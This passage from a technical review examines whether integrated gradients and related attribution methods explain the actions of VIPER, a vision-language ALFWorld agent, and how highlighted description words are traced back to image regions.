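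$$\nabla \log \pi(a) = \sum_b \pi(b)\,\big(\nabla F_a - \nabla F_b\big)$$

The gradient is an average of comparisons between the chosen action and every action, weighted by each action's probability. These weights change along the path. Near the baseline, where the description is blank, the rivals favoured by the goal and past actions have the most weight. Comparing the chosen action with a single named rival instead explains, more specifically, why the agent preferred it to that rival.

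Comparing the chosen action with a specific rival can also remove influences that the two share. For example, "take apple 1" and "take egg 1" both start with the token "take", so its log-probability cancels when one action's log-probability is subtracted from the other's. A word like "table" may make the agent more likely to take something, but that effect doesn't count towards the word's attribution in this comparison. If the policy divides each action's log-probability by its number of tokens, the cancellation is exact only when both actions have the same length.

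### Evidence from contrastive explanations

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, made the same argument for ordinary text. Given "Can you stop the dog from", the language model GPT-2 predicts "barking". Standard methods tend to give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". When they instead asked why the model preferred "barking" to "crying", the important word was "dog", and when they asked why it preferred "barking" to "walking", the important word was "stop".

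One of Yin and Neubig's methods multiplies the gradient at the real input by the token's embedding. Integrated gradients, which they did not use, reduces to this with a zero baseline and a single step. They tested the method on sentences where a grammatical rule determines which earlier word should matter. For example, "teenagers" should be the reason the model predicts "themselves" rather than "herself". Overall, contrastive scores identified the right word more reliably than ordinary scores, and their advantage tended to be larger when that word was further from the prediction. This is encouraging for agents, whose scene description may be several lines above the action.

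They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The students were right 61.4% of the time with the text alone, 64.0% with ordinary gradient scores and 65.6% with contrastive ones. In the half of the cases where GPT-2's prediction was wrong, these figures were 48.3%, 49.8% and 52.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Contrastive scores therefore helped the students a little on average but barely helped them anticipate errors, which are the main use for VIPER's explanations.

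More recent work combines contrastive targets with integrated gradients. *GrAInS* (2025) scores tokens by how much they shift the model toward a preferred output and away from a dispreferred one, and *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) does the same for a classifier's choice between two classes.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied action length, ran the closest test on agents in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. They explained errors that Qwen3-4B made on GAIA2, a benchmark of long agent tasks with prompts of about 12,000 tokens. They used a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation rather than integrated gradients. This method passes a score back through the network layer by layer. The score was the difference in logits between the first wrong token and a better alternative.

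Finding the alternative token was hard because Tan and colleagues required that swapping it in put the agent back on a correct course. Only 17% of the 300 GAIA2 failures had a pair that met their conditions. In most of those cases, they judged that the token scores were enough to reveal what went wrong, usually that the model gave too little weight to a relevant part of the prompt. But an error that a single token can repair is probably easier to explain than most. Tan and colleagues leave comparisons between whole steps to future work.

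Part of this difficulty doesn't arise for an ALFWorld agent, because the alternatives to its chosen action are whole actions from a known list. Someone still has to decide which alternative was right. In the candle example, it could be going to a cabinet or to any other place where a candle might be.

### Words that are not in the description

A word that is in neither the description nor the baseline always gets an attribution of zero, so the missing egg gets zero whichever rival action is used for comparison.

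For example, let $a$ and $e$ be the strengths of "apple" and "egg" in the description, and let the score for "take apple" be $2a - 3ae$. The real description contains only "apple", so the score is 2, and integrated gradients attributes all of it to "apple". Adding "egg" would lower the score to −1 and might well change the action, but "egg" still gets an attribution of 0.

The simplest way to find such an influence is to add "egg" to the description and see what the agent does. Another is to use a baseline description that contains both words. The score then rises from −1 at the baseline to 2 at the real input, and integrated gradients attributes the whole increase of 3 to the removal of "egg". Either way, the researcher must already suspect which missing word matters.

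The scores also don't show whether a word describes the scene accurately. If the vision-language model invents an object and the agent tries to pick it up, the word for that object will probably score highly and look like a sensible reason for the action.

### PRISM: asking for the missing words

In their slides on VIPER, Aissi and colleagues suggested that the two models should interact, for instance through questions about the image. They did this in PRISM, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

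In one example, the goal is to heat an egg, and the first description lists a table with plants, bottles and bowls. The language model generates questions such as "Do you see an egg?" and "Do you see a stove or heating source?", averaging two or three per step. These questions directly address omissions like the one in the apple example.

The rise in average success from VIPER's 75% to 80% doesn't seem to come from PRISM's larger vision model, Idefics-2. When Aissi and colleagues used Idefics-2 with Mistral-7B and trained by imitation only, they report 70% success without the questions and 77% with them. Replacing Mistral-7B with a Qwen3 model gave 69% and 75%. Each gain amounts to fewer than ten of the 134 test episodes, but it appears with both language models.

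Telling the vision-language model the goal lowered success with the Qwen3 version from 69% to 64%. In one case, the model reported a CD on the table when there was none, apparently because the goal involved a CD. Separate questions seem to be safer. The answers had an average F1 score of 0.92 when checked against the simulator's records. F1 combines how many reported objects are real with how many real objects the model reports. Aissi and colleagues also tried a set of predefined questions, which raised success from 75% to 77%. Replacing the model's answers to those questions with perfectly accurate ones did not raise success further, so wrong answers were probably not what limited the agent.

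The questions increase the time per step from 2.14 to 6.35 seconds. Aissi and colleagues argue that shorter episodes offset this, since the average number of steps falls from 20.9 to 17.1. But multiplying the time per step by the average number of steps gives about 109 seconds per episode, up from 45.

PRISM's rewritten descriptions could also make attributions more informative, because they sometimes mention that something is absent. In a navigation task, one description includes the phrase "there is no sign of a staircase" about the area to the left. Integrated gradients can score those words, but it could not score the absence of a staircase if the description didn't mention it. Aissi and colleagues report no attributions for PRISM, so it is unknown whether such phrases influence the agent's choices.

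## Do integrated gradients find the right words in a language model?

VIPER's highlighted words explain an action only if they are the words that influenced the language model. Integrated gradients may not find those words. It averages gradients at points between a baseline and the real input. This makes sense for an image, because the point halfway between a black image and a photograph is a darker photograph. But the point halfway between a blank embedding and the embedding of "egg" doesn't correspond to any word, and the language model was never trained on it.

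### Points that match no text

All the words of a description move along the straight line together. Halfway along, the model therefore receives a text in which every word's embedding is midway between the baseline and the real word, and the gradients there count as much as those close to the real text.

Checking that the attributions add up correctly does not reveal this problem. In the egg-and-microwave example, the score for "heat egg" was $2em + e$, and the attributions were 2 for "egg" and 1 for "microwave". Suppose a second model has the score

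$$F = 2em + e + 6e(1-e)m$$

The extra term is zero whenever $e$ and $m$ are each 0 or 1, so the two models give the same score to every text, whether or not it contains these words. The term is not zero between those values, and it changes the attributions to 1 for "egg" and 2 for "microwave". The attributions still add up to 3, but integrated gradients ranks the words in opposite orders for the two models.

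Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measured the average distance from each point on the path to its nearest word embedding. For the small language model DistilBERT on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the average was 0.344 on the straight line and about 0.23 on the paths they designed to replace it.

### Three ways to change the path

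Sanyal and Ren's method, discretized integrated gradients, builds a separate path for each word, from the real embedding back to a padding token:

1. Look up the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary and choose one as an anchor.
2. Adjust any of the anchor's numbers that do not lie between the current word and the baseline, so that every number moves steadily towards the baseline.
3. Use the adjusted anchor as the next point on the path, and search again from the anchor.
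4. At each point, multiply the gradient by the step to the next point, and add up the results.

One version chooses the anchor that needs the smallest adjustment. Another chooses the anchor with the most numbers already in the right range.

Sanyal and Ren tested their method on three models that classify reviews as positive or negative, with three datasets each. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is the fall in the predicted class's probability after deleting the 20% of words with the highest scores. A larger fall means the highest-scoring words mattered more to the prediction. For DistilBERT on SST2, the fall was 0.31 with their method and 0.25 with ordinary integrated gradients. They report that their method did better in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

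In the ninth combination, the model RoBERTa on IMDB reviews, the new paths were also closer to real words, but ordinary integrated gradients found the more influential words. So staying close to real words does not guarantee better attributions.

Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, raised a different objection, that moving all the words at once can produce a sentence with a different meaning even if every point on the path resembles a word. Sequential integrated gradients therefore moves one word at a time and leaves the others unchanged. Enguehard also replaced the padding token with the mask token, which models like BERT learn to treat as a stand-in for a hidden word. The padding token isn't trained for this role, so its embedding could happen to lie close to that of a meaningful word.

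The sequential method satisfies completeness only for each word separately. Let $\bar{x}^i$ be the sentence with word $i$ masked. Before a final rescaling, the scores for the dimensions of word $i$ add up to

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij} = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$$

The right-hand side is the effect of masking the word. In the egg example with a zero baseline, the method gives 3 to "egg" and 2 to "microwave", the same as deleting each word separately, so the total is again 5 rather than 3. If one score per word is enough, the integral is unnecessary, because running the model once more with the word masked gives the same number. Enguehard's version computes a separate integral for every word, which took about five days for 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT.

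In Enguehard's tests, the sequential method usually did best. For BERT on SST2, its comprehensiveness was 0.392, compared with 0.345 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.287 for the discretized method. But the sequential method has a built-in advantage, because these tests remove the top-scoring words and measure the effect, which is close to what it calculates.

Enguehard also found that, with the mask token as the baseline, ordinary integrated gradients had better comprehensiveness than the discretized method in all nine combinations. This result matters more for the original objection, because much of the earlier problem may have come from the padding baseline rather than the straight-line path.

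Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) returned to paths through real words in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*. They pointed out that the 2021 method can place its points unevenly, or far from both the word and the baseline. Their method marks evenly spaced points on the straight line, then chooses an anchor word near each one and adjusts it in the same way as before. For DistilBERT on SST2, comprehensiveness rose from 0.301 with the 2021 method to 0.389 with theirs.

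This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the path, because Sinha Roy and Kundu also switched to the mask token. Their figures for ordinary integrated gradients on SST2 are identical to Sanyal and Ren's, which used padding. Enguehard reports 0.445 for ordinary integrated gradients with the mask token on the same model and dataset, although the two papers may differ in how they removed words. Sinha Roy and Kundu don't compare their method with the sequential one.

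| Method | Path | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Discretized | Each word passes through points near real words | In theory, but with a median error of 30–110% |
| Sequential | One word moves while the others stay fixed | Only for each word separately |
| Uniform discretized | As discretized, but anchored to evenly spaced points | In theory, but with a median error of 15–31% |

Sinha Roy and Kundu measured the errors in the table. Both discretized methods would satisfy completeness exactly with enough points along the path, but in practice they take a few large steps. For comparison, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended using enough steps to bring the error within 5%.

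The experiments with all three methods used models like BERT, which read a whole text and classify it or find an answer in it. An agent's language model generates text from left to right. A researcher could compute the discretized paths for such a model, because they need only a table of word embeddings. A bigger obstacle is that models like GPT-2 have no mask token. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest zeros or padding instead, but this means using the baseline that Enguehard found inferior. Enguehard suggests applying the sequential method to GPT-2 by keeping earlier tokens fixed and hiding later ones, but did not test this.

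### Distortions in larger models

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) examined the straight path in a model that generates text. In their example, LLaMA-3.2 with 1 billion parameters predicts that a person is "liberal", and the decisive clue is the word "Columbia". The gradient at the real input is largest for that word, but integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives much of the credit to the first few tokens.

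Liu and colleagues plotted the size of each token's gradient at several points on the path:

- Close to the baseline, at $\alpha \approx 0.01$, the gradients are large and concentrated on the first tokens. Liu and colleagues trace this to the "attention sink", the tendency of language models to direct a lot of attention to the start of a text whatever it contains.
- Further along, the largest gradients often belong to function words such as "and".
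- Close to the real input, "Columbia" stands out again.

The gradients near the baseline are large, so they dominate the average. This is direct evidence for the off-path objection, but it comes from a single sentence.

Liu and colleagues also ran a deletion test on six models. They used 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, where predicting the last word requires the wider context, and 1,000 German texts with English translations. They replaced the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with the highest scores by zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. The table shows four of the twelve combinations, and a larger fall is better:

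| Model and dataset | Random tokens | Integrated gradients | Gradient at the real input | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | 0.23 | 0.69 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.41 |
| Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | 0.29 | 1.50 | 1.78 | 1.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | 0.18 | 1.34 | 1.06 | 1.20 |

Fisher Scope, one of Liu and colleagues' own methods, measures a token's influence on the probabilities of all possible next tokens rather than just one.

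Integrated gradients outperformed the other methods only for Gemma-3 4B on translation, and that lead disappeared when Liu and colleagues replaced the deleted tokens with padding instead of zeros. They conclude that the method "performs poorly for LLMs", but their results support a weaker conclusion. Integrated gradients always beat random choice, and it beat the plain gradient in five of the twelve combinations, including all four with Qwen2.5 models. How poorly it performs seems to depend on the model, and it did very badly with LLaMA-3.2 3B.

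Liu and colleagues also scored each token by the length of its attribution vector, which discards the sign. A token that made the correct word less likely could rank near the top, and deleting it would raise that word's probability instead of lowering it. Summing the signed attributions might have done better in this test.

### Why the same method worked well for steering

*GrAInS* points the other way. It uses attributions to change a model's behaviour, for example to make its answers more truthful:

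1. For each of 50 example questions, integrated gradients scores the tokens by how much they favour a good answer over a bad one.
2. The three tokens that most favour the good answer are replaced with a baseline, and so, separately, are the three that most favour the bad one.
3. The resulting changes in the model's internal activations are combined into one direction for each layer.
4. When the model answers new questions, the method adds that direction to its activations.

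*GrAInS* compared several ways of choosing the tokens, using Llama-3.1-8B and three tests, which measured truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a given text. Average accuracy was 59.75% with integrated gradients, 58.17% with SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), 55.36% with plain gradients and 52.81% with random tokens. SmoothGrad was slightly ahead on faithfulness.

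This result doesn't contradict the deletion test. Liu and colleagues check whether the scores pick out the right tokens in each passage, while *GrAInS* uses the scores to find a direction that works on average across many questions. If integrated gradients picks a wrong token in ten of the 50 examples, the other 40 can still give a good direction, but its explanations of those ten answers would be wrong.

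The sign of the scores also matters more in *GrAInS*, because the method has to separate tokens that favour the good answer from tokens that favour the bad one. In a deletion test, removing the most negative tokens made the model prefer the good answer more strongly, and removing the most positive ones had the opposite effect. So the signed scores carried information about individual tokens.

The deletion test by Liu and colleagues is closer to the task of explaining one of an agent's actions, while the steering result is more relevant for finding a tendency across many actions.

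### A test with a known answer

In most texts, nobody knows which words a model relied on. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, avoided this problem by designing prompts with one decisive example. A model might see that "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", which fits both adding two letters and doubling the number of letters. A third example, "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. The model then has to apply the rule to "i".

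Four other tasks worked the same way, with rules about the position of a letter, the choice of verb, the tense of a verb and the presence of an adjective. In a sixth, simpler task, the model only had to look up a value given earlier in the prompt. Ye and colleagues wrote 360 questions per task, with 10, 50 or 100 examples in the prompt. They trained six models on the tasks, including Mistral-7B, which VIPER also uses, and kept only the questions the models answered correctly.

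They then added up the attributions for the tokens of each example and checked whether the decisive example came first, or at least in the top two. They compared four attribution methods:

- erasure, which hides one example at a time and measures the change in the answer's probability
- gradient norm, the size of the gradient at the real input
- input times gradient, which multiplies that gradient by the embedding
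- integrated gradients with a zero baseline

Erasure generally did best. Among the gradient methods, gradient norm tended to be the best, and integrated gradients was the worst in all six tasks. Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, but they still did well as the number of examples grew.

Ye and colleagues suggest a reason related to the off-path objection. A partly blanked prompt may no longer define the same task, so gradients computed on it may relate to a different task from the one the model solved.

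The comparison was somewhat unfair to integrated gradients. Ye and colleagues gave the other three methods a contrastive target, the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the answer the wrong rule would give, but used only the probability of the correct answer for integrated gradients. Yin and Neubig found that contrastive targets help, so this difference could explain some of the gap.

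Even erasure often missed the decisive example. With Gemma-2-2B, it ranked that example in the top two 93% of the time in the letter-adding task, but only 53–59% of the time in the other four tasks with competing rules. Ye and colleagues found that the model had a default rule. In the letter-position task without the decisive example, the model was right 98% of the time when its default rule was correct and 0.5% of the time when that rule was wrong.

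When the default happened to be correct, hiding the decisive example changed little. It seems wrong to count this against erasure, because the model did not need the example in those cases, even though a reader would need it to work out the rule. An agent's habits could have the same effect. If it always opens the fridge on entering a kitchen, the word "fridge" in the description may have little influence, even if it looks like a sensible reason.

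All the methods did worse when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. In the letter-adding task with a version of Gemma-2-27B, integrated gradients ranked the decisive example in the top two 22.7% of the time, compared with 37.6% for gradient norm, 17.4% for erasure and about 20% for random choice. Erasure gave 82% of its total score to the written reasoning, presumably because the reasoning already contained most of what the model needed. If an agent reasons in text before it acts, scores computed at the moment of action would likewise mostly go to its own reasoning, and a researcher would need a further calculation to trace that reasoning back to the scene description.

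### Blanking only the content

Ye and colleagues also tried padding as the baseline for integrated gradients on Gemma-2-2B, but it did worse than zeros in every task. They blanked the whole prompt in both cases, whereas Jiang and colleagues blanked only the user's words and the picture. Jiang and colleagues kept the template and special tokens, such as the markers for the start of the user's turn. They also kept the attention mask fixed, so the model still processed the same number of positions.

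They applied this to one word, "nature", which Qwen2.5-VL had to rate from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). People had rated it 2.92 on average. With a plain white picture, the model output 3, and the picture's tokens received 0.2% of the total absolute attribution. With a photograph from Wikimedia, the model output 5, and the picture's share rose to 9.9%. This increase is what one would expect if the photograph misled the model, although the text still received most of the attribution.

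This kind of baseline could reduce the distortion that Liu and colleagues found, because the first tokens of the prompt usually belong to the template, so they stay unchanged along the whole path and get no attribution. For an agent, a researcher could keep the instructions, goal and past actions, and blank only the scene description. The points between the baseline and the full prompt would still contain half-words, and the work on VIPER and PRISM doesn't compare this baseline with a fully blank one in a deletion test on an agent's prompts.

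### A limit on complete and linear methods

A better path or baseline cannot remove every problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that if an attribution method is both complete and linear, as integrated gradients is, then in the worst case no way of inferring the model's behavior near the input from the attributions alone is more reliable than random guessing. For example, someone who sees only the attributions may do no better than chance at predicting whether the model's output would rise or fall if a feature increased. The proof assumes that the model could be any function from a fairly rich class, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

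For example, suppose the score depends on one feature, the strength $m$ of "microwave", and compare $F = m$ with $F = 4m - 3m^2$. Both scores rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, so by completeness the attribution is 1 in both cases. But at the real input, the first has a slope of 1 and the second has a slope of −2. The attribution doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the scores at the two ends of the path.

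The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that attributions are useless for the language models people train. Whether an attribution is useful also depends on the question. In this example, the attribution of 1 is exactly the effect of removing the word, but it does not predict the effect of a small change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question concretely and then running the model on suitably changed inputs. For example, a researcher can test whether the agent would still heat the egg if the description didn't mention a microwave.

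### Deleting and swapping words in an agent's description

For an agent like VIPER, the check could go as follows:

1. Record the goal, past actions, description and permitted actions at one step, with the probability of each action.
2. Rank the words of the description by attribution.
3. Delete the top word, compute the probabilities again, and note whether the most probable action changes.
4. Do the same with a randomly chosen word of the same kind, for example another noun.
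5. Replace the top word with a different object and see whether the action changes accordingly.
6. Repeat this for many steps, including some where the agent failed.

If deleting top-scoring words changes the action in 40% of cases and deleting random nouns changes it in 35%, the attributions are little better than picking nouns at random. This comparison is needed because any deletion can disturb the model, especially if it leaves an ungrammatical sentence. Swapping "egg" for "apple" instead keeps the sentence grammatical.

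Swapping "apple" into the description doesn't make "take apple" available in ALFWorld, because the simulator provides the list of actions. The researcher has to add that action by hand, which is possible because the policy can score any list of actions.

If deleting a word doesn't change the action, that doesn't prove the word was irrelevant. The description might mention the egg twice, so that deleting either mention has no effect, or the past actions might show that the agent is holding it. Deleting all mentions together helps. Researchers should also report the probabilities, since a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 is a large effect even if the agent still heats the egg.

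A researcher can test every word of a short description, such as VIPER's, by deleting each one in turn. With 30 words and 20 permitted actions, this takes 600 runs of the model. Integrated gradients with 50 steps takes 1,000 runs if the target is the policy probability, because each step has to score all 20 actions, and each run also needs a gradient. Attributions become more useful for combinations of words, since 30 words form 435 pairs, and for prompts with thousands of tokens, where they can narrow down which deletions to try.

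## From the chosen words to regions of the image

VIPER's first pass ends with one or two highlighted words, such as "egg" and "microwave". Its second pass runs integrated gradients again inside the vision-language model Florence-2 to find the part of the camera image that each word came from. This produces a box around an object, which a person can understand at a glance. However, the box depends on several steps besides the gradients, and it relates to why Florence-2 wrote the word, not why the agent acted.

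### From a word to a box

Aissi and colleagues treat each highlighted word separately. For "egg", the steps are:

1. Compute integrated gradients from the word to the image, which gives a heatmap.
2. Find the heatmap's connected components, which are patches of adjoining highlighted pixels.
3. Keep the top $n$ components, where $n$ is the number of such objects in the description. For "an egg", $n$ is 1.
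4. Use these components as starting points for the watershed algorithm. It treats the image as a landscape with ridges along the edges of objects, and floods it from each starting point until the water reaches a ridge.
5. Take the flooded area as the object's mask and draw a bounding box around it.

The target score for the first step is presumably the log-probability of "egg" at its position in the description, given the image and the preceding words. Aissi and colleagues don't state the baseline image. If it is black, black pixels get zero attribution. One of VIPER's descriptions includes "a black fridge", and with that baseline the heatmap for "fridge" would have to lie on the fridge's lighter parts or its surroundings.

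The count $n$ also causes difficulties. Florence-2 sometimes writes just "eggs", without a number. If $n$ is 1, the procedure always returns one region, however weak or scattered the heatmap is.

The watershed step makes the result look more precise than the attributions are. Even if the largest component covers only a small part of the egg, the flood spreads to the egg's edge. The mask's clean outline comes from the edges in the image, so it doesn't show how much of the egg the heatmap covered.

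Aissi and colleagues describe the procedure as weakly supervised instance segmentation, which means outlining individual objects without training on outlines. They illustrate it with examples but don't report how accurately it locates objects, such as how often the box contains the right one. The simulator records every object's position, so they could have measured this.

### The heatmap of an agent without a text step

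For comparison, Aissi and colleagues computed integrated gradients for the image-input agent, directly from the action to the pixels. In the two decisions they show, the heatmaps were noisy and the bounding box covered the whole image, which they count in favour of the text step.

The comparison is not clear-cut, because the two heatmaps explain different things. VIPER's heatmap is tidier partly because it is easier to locate a word such as "egg", which usually refers to one place in the image, than to explain an action such as "go to cabinet 4", which could depend on most of the room. A spread-out heatmap might be a correct explanation of such an action.

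Florence-2 is also far smaller than Idefics-2, which the image-input agent uses. A box around everything highlighted is very sensitive to noise, because two stray pixels in opposite corners would make it cover the whole image. VIPER's procedure removes such pixels by keeping only the top $n$ components, but an action has no object count to set $n$. Aissi and colleagues do not say how they drew the box for the image-input agent. A fairer test would compute heatmaps for the same word in both models and process them the same way.

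### Why no gradient crosses the text

Integrated gradients can't be run in a single pass from VIPER's action back to the pixels, because the description that Florence-2 passes to Mistral-7B consists of discrete words. At each position, Florence-2 outputs the token with the highest score. Suppose "egg" has a probability of 0.6 and "apple" has 0.4. Darkening a few pixels slightly might change these to 0.59 and 0.41, but Florence-2 still outputs "egg", so Mistral-7B receives the same text, the action's score doesn't change, and the gradient is zero. If the pixels darken enough for "apple" to overtake "egg", the text changes and the action's score jumps, so it has no gradient at that point.

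A researcher could get a gradient by giving Mistral-7B a blend of word embeddings, weighted by Florence-2's probabilities. But that gradient would explain an agent that reads blends of words, while the agent that acted read the words Florence-2 chose.

VIPER therefore uses two calculations with a selection between them. The first divides up the change in the action's score, and the second divides up the change in the score of a single word. Completeness holds within each calculation but not across the two. The selection also discards the words' scores, so a word with a score of 2 and a word with a score of 1 get the same kind of box.

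### Passing the credit back with weights

A simple alternative is to keep the scores and use them as weights. In the egg-and-microwave example, "egg" scored 2 and "microwave" scored 1. Suppose that the heatmap for "egg" puts 80% of its attribution on the egg and 20% on the counter, and the heatmap for "microwave" puts 70% on the microwave and 30% on the counter. Each region then receives its share of each word's score:

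| Region | From "egg" | From "microwave" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Microwave | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Counter | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The totals add up to the action's score of 3. The counter gets as much as the microwave because it contributed a little to both words. VIPER's boxes would probably not show this, since the counter is not the main region for either word.

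This calculation resembles published rules for explaining a series of models in which each model takes the previous one's output as its input. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) presents one such rule. Shapley values divide a total among contributors by averaging each one's effect over all the orders in which they could be added. In the egg example, the Shapley values happen to be 2 and 1, the same as the integrated gradients.

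The rule generalises the "rescale rule" of DeepLIFT, which *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) writes out for a single network. Let $h$ be an intermediate value, $h'$ its value at the baseline, and $\phi(h)$ the credit it receives for the final output. If input $i$ accounts for $c_i$ of the change in $h$, its credit is

$$\phi_i = \frac{\phi(h)}{h - h'}\, c_i$$

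Suppose the log-probability of "egg" rises by 5 from the baseline image to the real one, and the egg region accounts for 4 of this and the counter for 1. With $\phi(h) = 2$, the egg region gets $\frac{2}{5} \times 4 = 1.6$ and the counter gets $\frac{2}{5} \times 1 = 0.4$, as in the table.

But VIPER does not meet the rule's conditions, because the rule needs $h$ to be the same number in both calculations. The first pass assigns credit to the embedding of "egg", while the second explains the log-probability of "egg". Combining them assumes that whatever made the word more probable also deserves credit, in the same proportions, for the word's effect on the action. The mathematics does not guarantee this, though it seems reasonable.

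The baselines have to match as well. In a series of models, the second model's baseline is the first model's output for its own baseline. If the image baseline is black, the baseline description should therefore be what Florence-2 writes about a black image, perhaps a sentence saying the image is dark. A first pass that uses padding tokens as its baseline doesn't meet this condition.

Negative attributions can make the weights extreme. If the egg region contributes +6 to the word's log-probability and the counter −5, their total is only 1, so the rule turns a word score of 2 into +12 for the egg and −10 for the counter. The table avoids this only because all its shares are positive.

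Even in an ordinary network, where $h$ is a single number throughout, the result is an approximation. The 2022 review *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* explains that DeepLIFT's layer-by-layer calculation gives biased estimates of Shapley values. So the weighted alternative would be a useful way to keep information that VIPER discards, but its totals are not exact contributions to the action.

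### Words that come from other words

A vision-language model generates each word based on the image and the words before it. After "a kitchen with a sink and a", the word "tap" is likely whatever the image shows. Florence-2 also seems to use stock phrases, as many of its descriptions in VIPER end by mentioning a wall in the background. A heatmap for "tap" or "wall" will have a hottest region even if the image had little influence on the word, and VIPER's procedure will draw a box around that region.

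A word's total attribution equals the change in its log-probability from the baseline image to the real one. If the total is 5 for "egg" and 0.2 for "tap", the image directly supports "egg" far more strongly. A heatmap that scales each word's scores to the same colour range hides this difference.

A small total doesn't prove that the image was irrelevant, because the image may have led Florence-2 to write "kitchen", which may then have led to "tap". To find this indirect influence, a researcher would have to trace "tap" to "kitchen" and then "kitchen" to the image. PRISM's rewritten descriptions add another text step to trace.

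Florence-2's settings can also affect which word appears. Aissi and colleagues penalized repeated words and phrases to reduce invented objects. If the description has already mentioned an apple, the penalty might lower the score for "apple" below the score for "tomato" when Florence-2 names the next object. A heatmap for "tomato" would show which regions of the image supported that word, but not that the penalty had led Florence-2 to choose it over "apple".

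### Token Activation Map

In 2025 and 2026, three groups developed methods for tracing a generated word to an image that take the surrounding text into account. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, start from an example in which the model Qwen2-VL-2B mentions a plate and then a fork. The ordinary heatmap for "fork" also highlights the plate. They attribute this to interference from the earlier word and remove it by subtraction:

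1. For each patch of the image, multiply the model's final internal representation of the patch by the output weights for "fork", and keep the positive results. This gives the raw map.
2. Compute the same kind of map for every earlier word, including those in the prompt.
3. Average the earlier maps, giving more weight to words more closely related to "fork". Earlier occurrences of "fork" itself get no weight.
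4. Multiply the average by the factor that makes it fit the raw map best, subtract it, and again keep the positive results.
5. Smooth the map with a filter that sorts the nine values in each 3-by-3 window and gives the most weight to the middle one.

For example, suppose the raw map for "fork" has a value of 3 on the fork and 4 on the plate, and the average of the earlier maps has 0 on the fork and 2 on the plate. The best-fitting factor is 2. Subtracting twice the average leaves 3 on the fork and 0 on the plate.

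Li and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 photographs with captions and hand-drawn object outlines. For object words, they measured the highlighted area's overlap with the outline, as a percentage of the area covered by either. For function words, such as "the" and "and", they measured how much of the image stayed unhighlighted, since these words should not have a region. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two:

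| Version, with Qwen2-VL-2B | Object words | Function words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw map | 21.2% | 51.9% | 30.1% |
| With subtraction | 22.4% | 69.0% | 33.8% |
| With filter | 24.8% | 43.3% | 31.6% |
| With both | 27.4% | 68.4% | 39.1% |

The subtraction mainly cleared the maps of function words. On its own, it raised the overlap for objects by only about one point, which is surprising given the fork example. The new filter is not essential either, because using an ordinary Gaussian blur instead gives a combined score of 38.2%. The full method improved the combined score on all seven models tested.

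These tests measure whether a map matches the object a person would point to, not whether the model used that region. In the supplement to *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, Li and colleagues argue that the usual check, hiding parts of the image, is invalid here because the model then writes different text. This isn't convincing, since a researcher can keep the original text fixed and measure how its probability changes.

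The supplement also describes a placebo test, in which replacing a word's raw map with that of a random earlier word reduced the overlap for objects to 6.2%. This shows that the maps are specific to their words. It does not support the causal language that Li and colleagues use for the subtraction, because the test doesn't change the model's input.

In VIPER, Token Activation Map would replace the integrated gradients in step 1 and would probably give the watershed cleaner starting points. But the subtraction could remove real evidence. If Florence-2 recognised a blurry fork partly because it lay beside a plate, the method would erase the plate, which is part of the explanation for "fork". The resulting map would locate the fork better but be worse for explaining the word. The maps also don't satisfy completeness, so a researcher who used them in the weighted calculation would be assuming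 that their shares reflect contributions.

It is also unclear whether Token Activation Map would work with Florence-2. Li and colleagues tested it on models whose language model processes both image patches and text, so the output weights apply to both. Florence-2 processes the image in an encoder and writes the text with a separate decoder. Researchers have applied Token Activation Map to navigation agents, which act on images directly.

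### DEX-AR

Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, include Florence-2 in their tests. Their method uses attention heads, the components of a language model that determine how much each position draws on every other position. For one generated word, it works as follows:

1. At each layer, apply the model's output weights to the intermediate representation, which gives a provisional score for the word.
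2. Compute the gradient of this score with respect to each head's attention to the image patches and to the text.
3. Weight each head by its largest gradient for an image patch minus its largest for a text token. If the difference is negative, the head gets no weight.
4. Add up the weighted image gradients over all heads and layers to get the heatmap.

The same difference, computed from the largest gradients across all heads and layers, gives a weight for the whole word. A word that depends more on the text gets a weight of zero and drops out of the heatmap for the full sentence.

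To test this word weight, Bousselham and colleagues built sentences with known filler words, such as "I see a dog as well as a chair". With both filters, a measure of the weight on object words relative to filler rose from 9.16 to 96.12 for LLaVA-1.5. This case is easy because "as well as" plainly has no region in the image. A word like "tap" is harder because it names an object but may still come from the preceding text.

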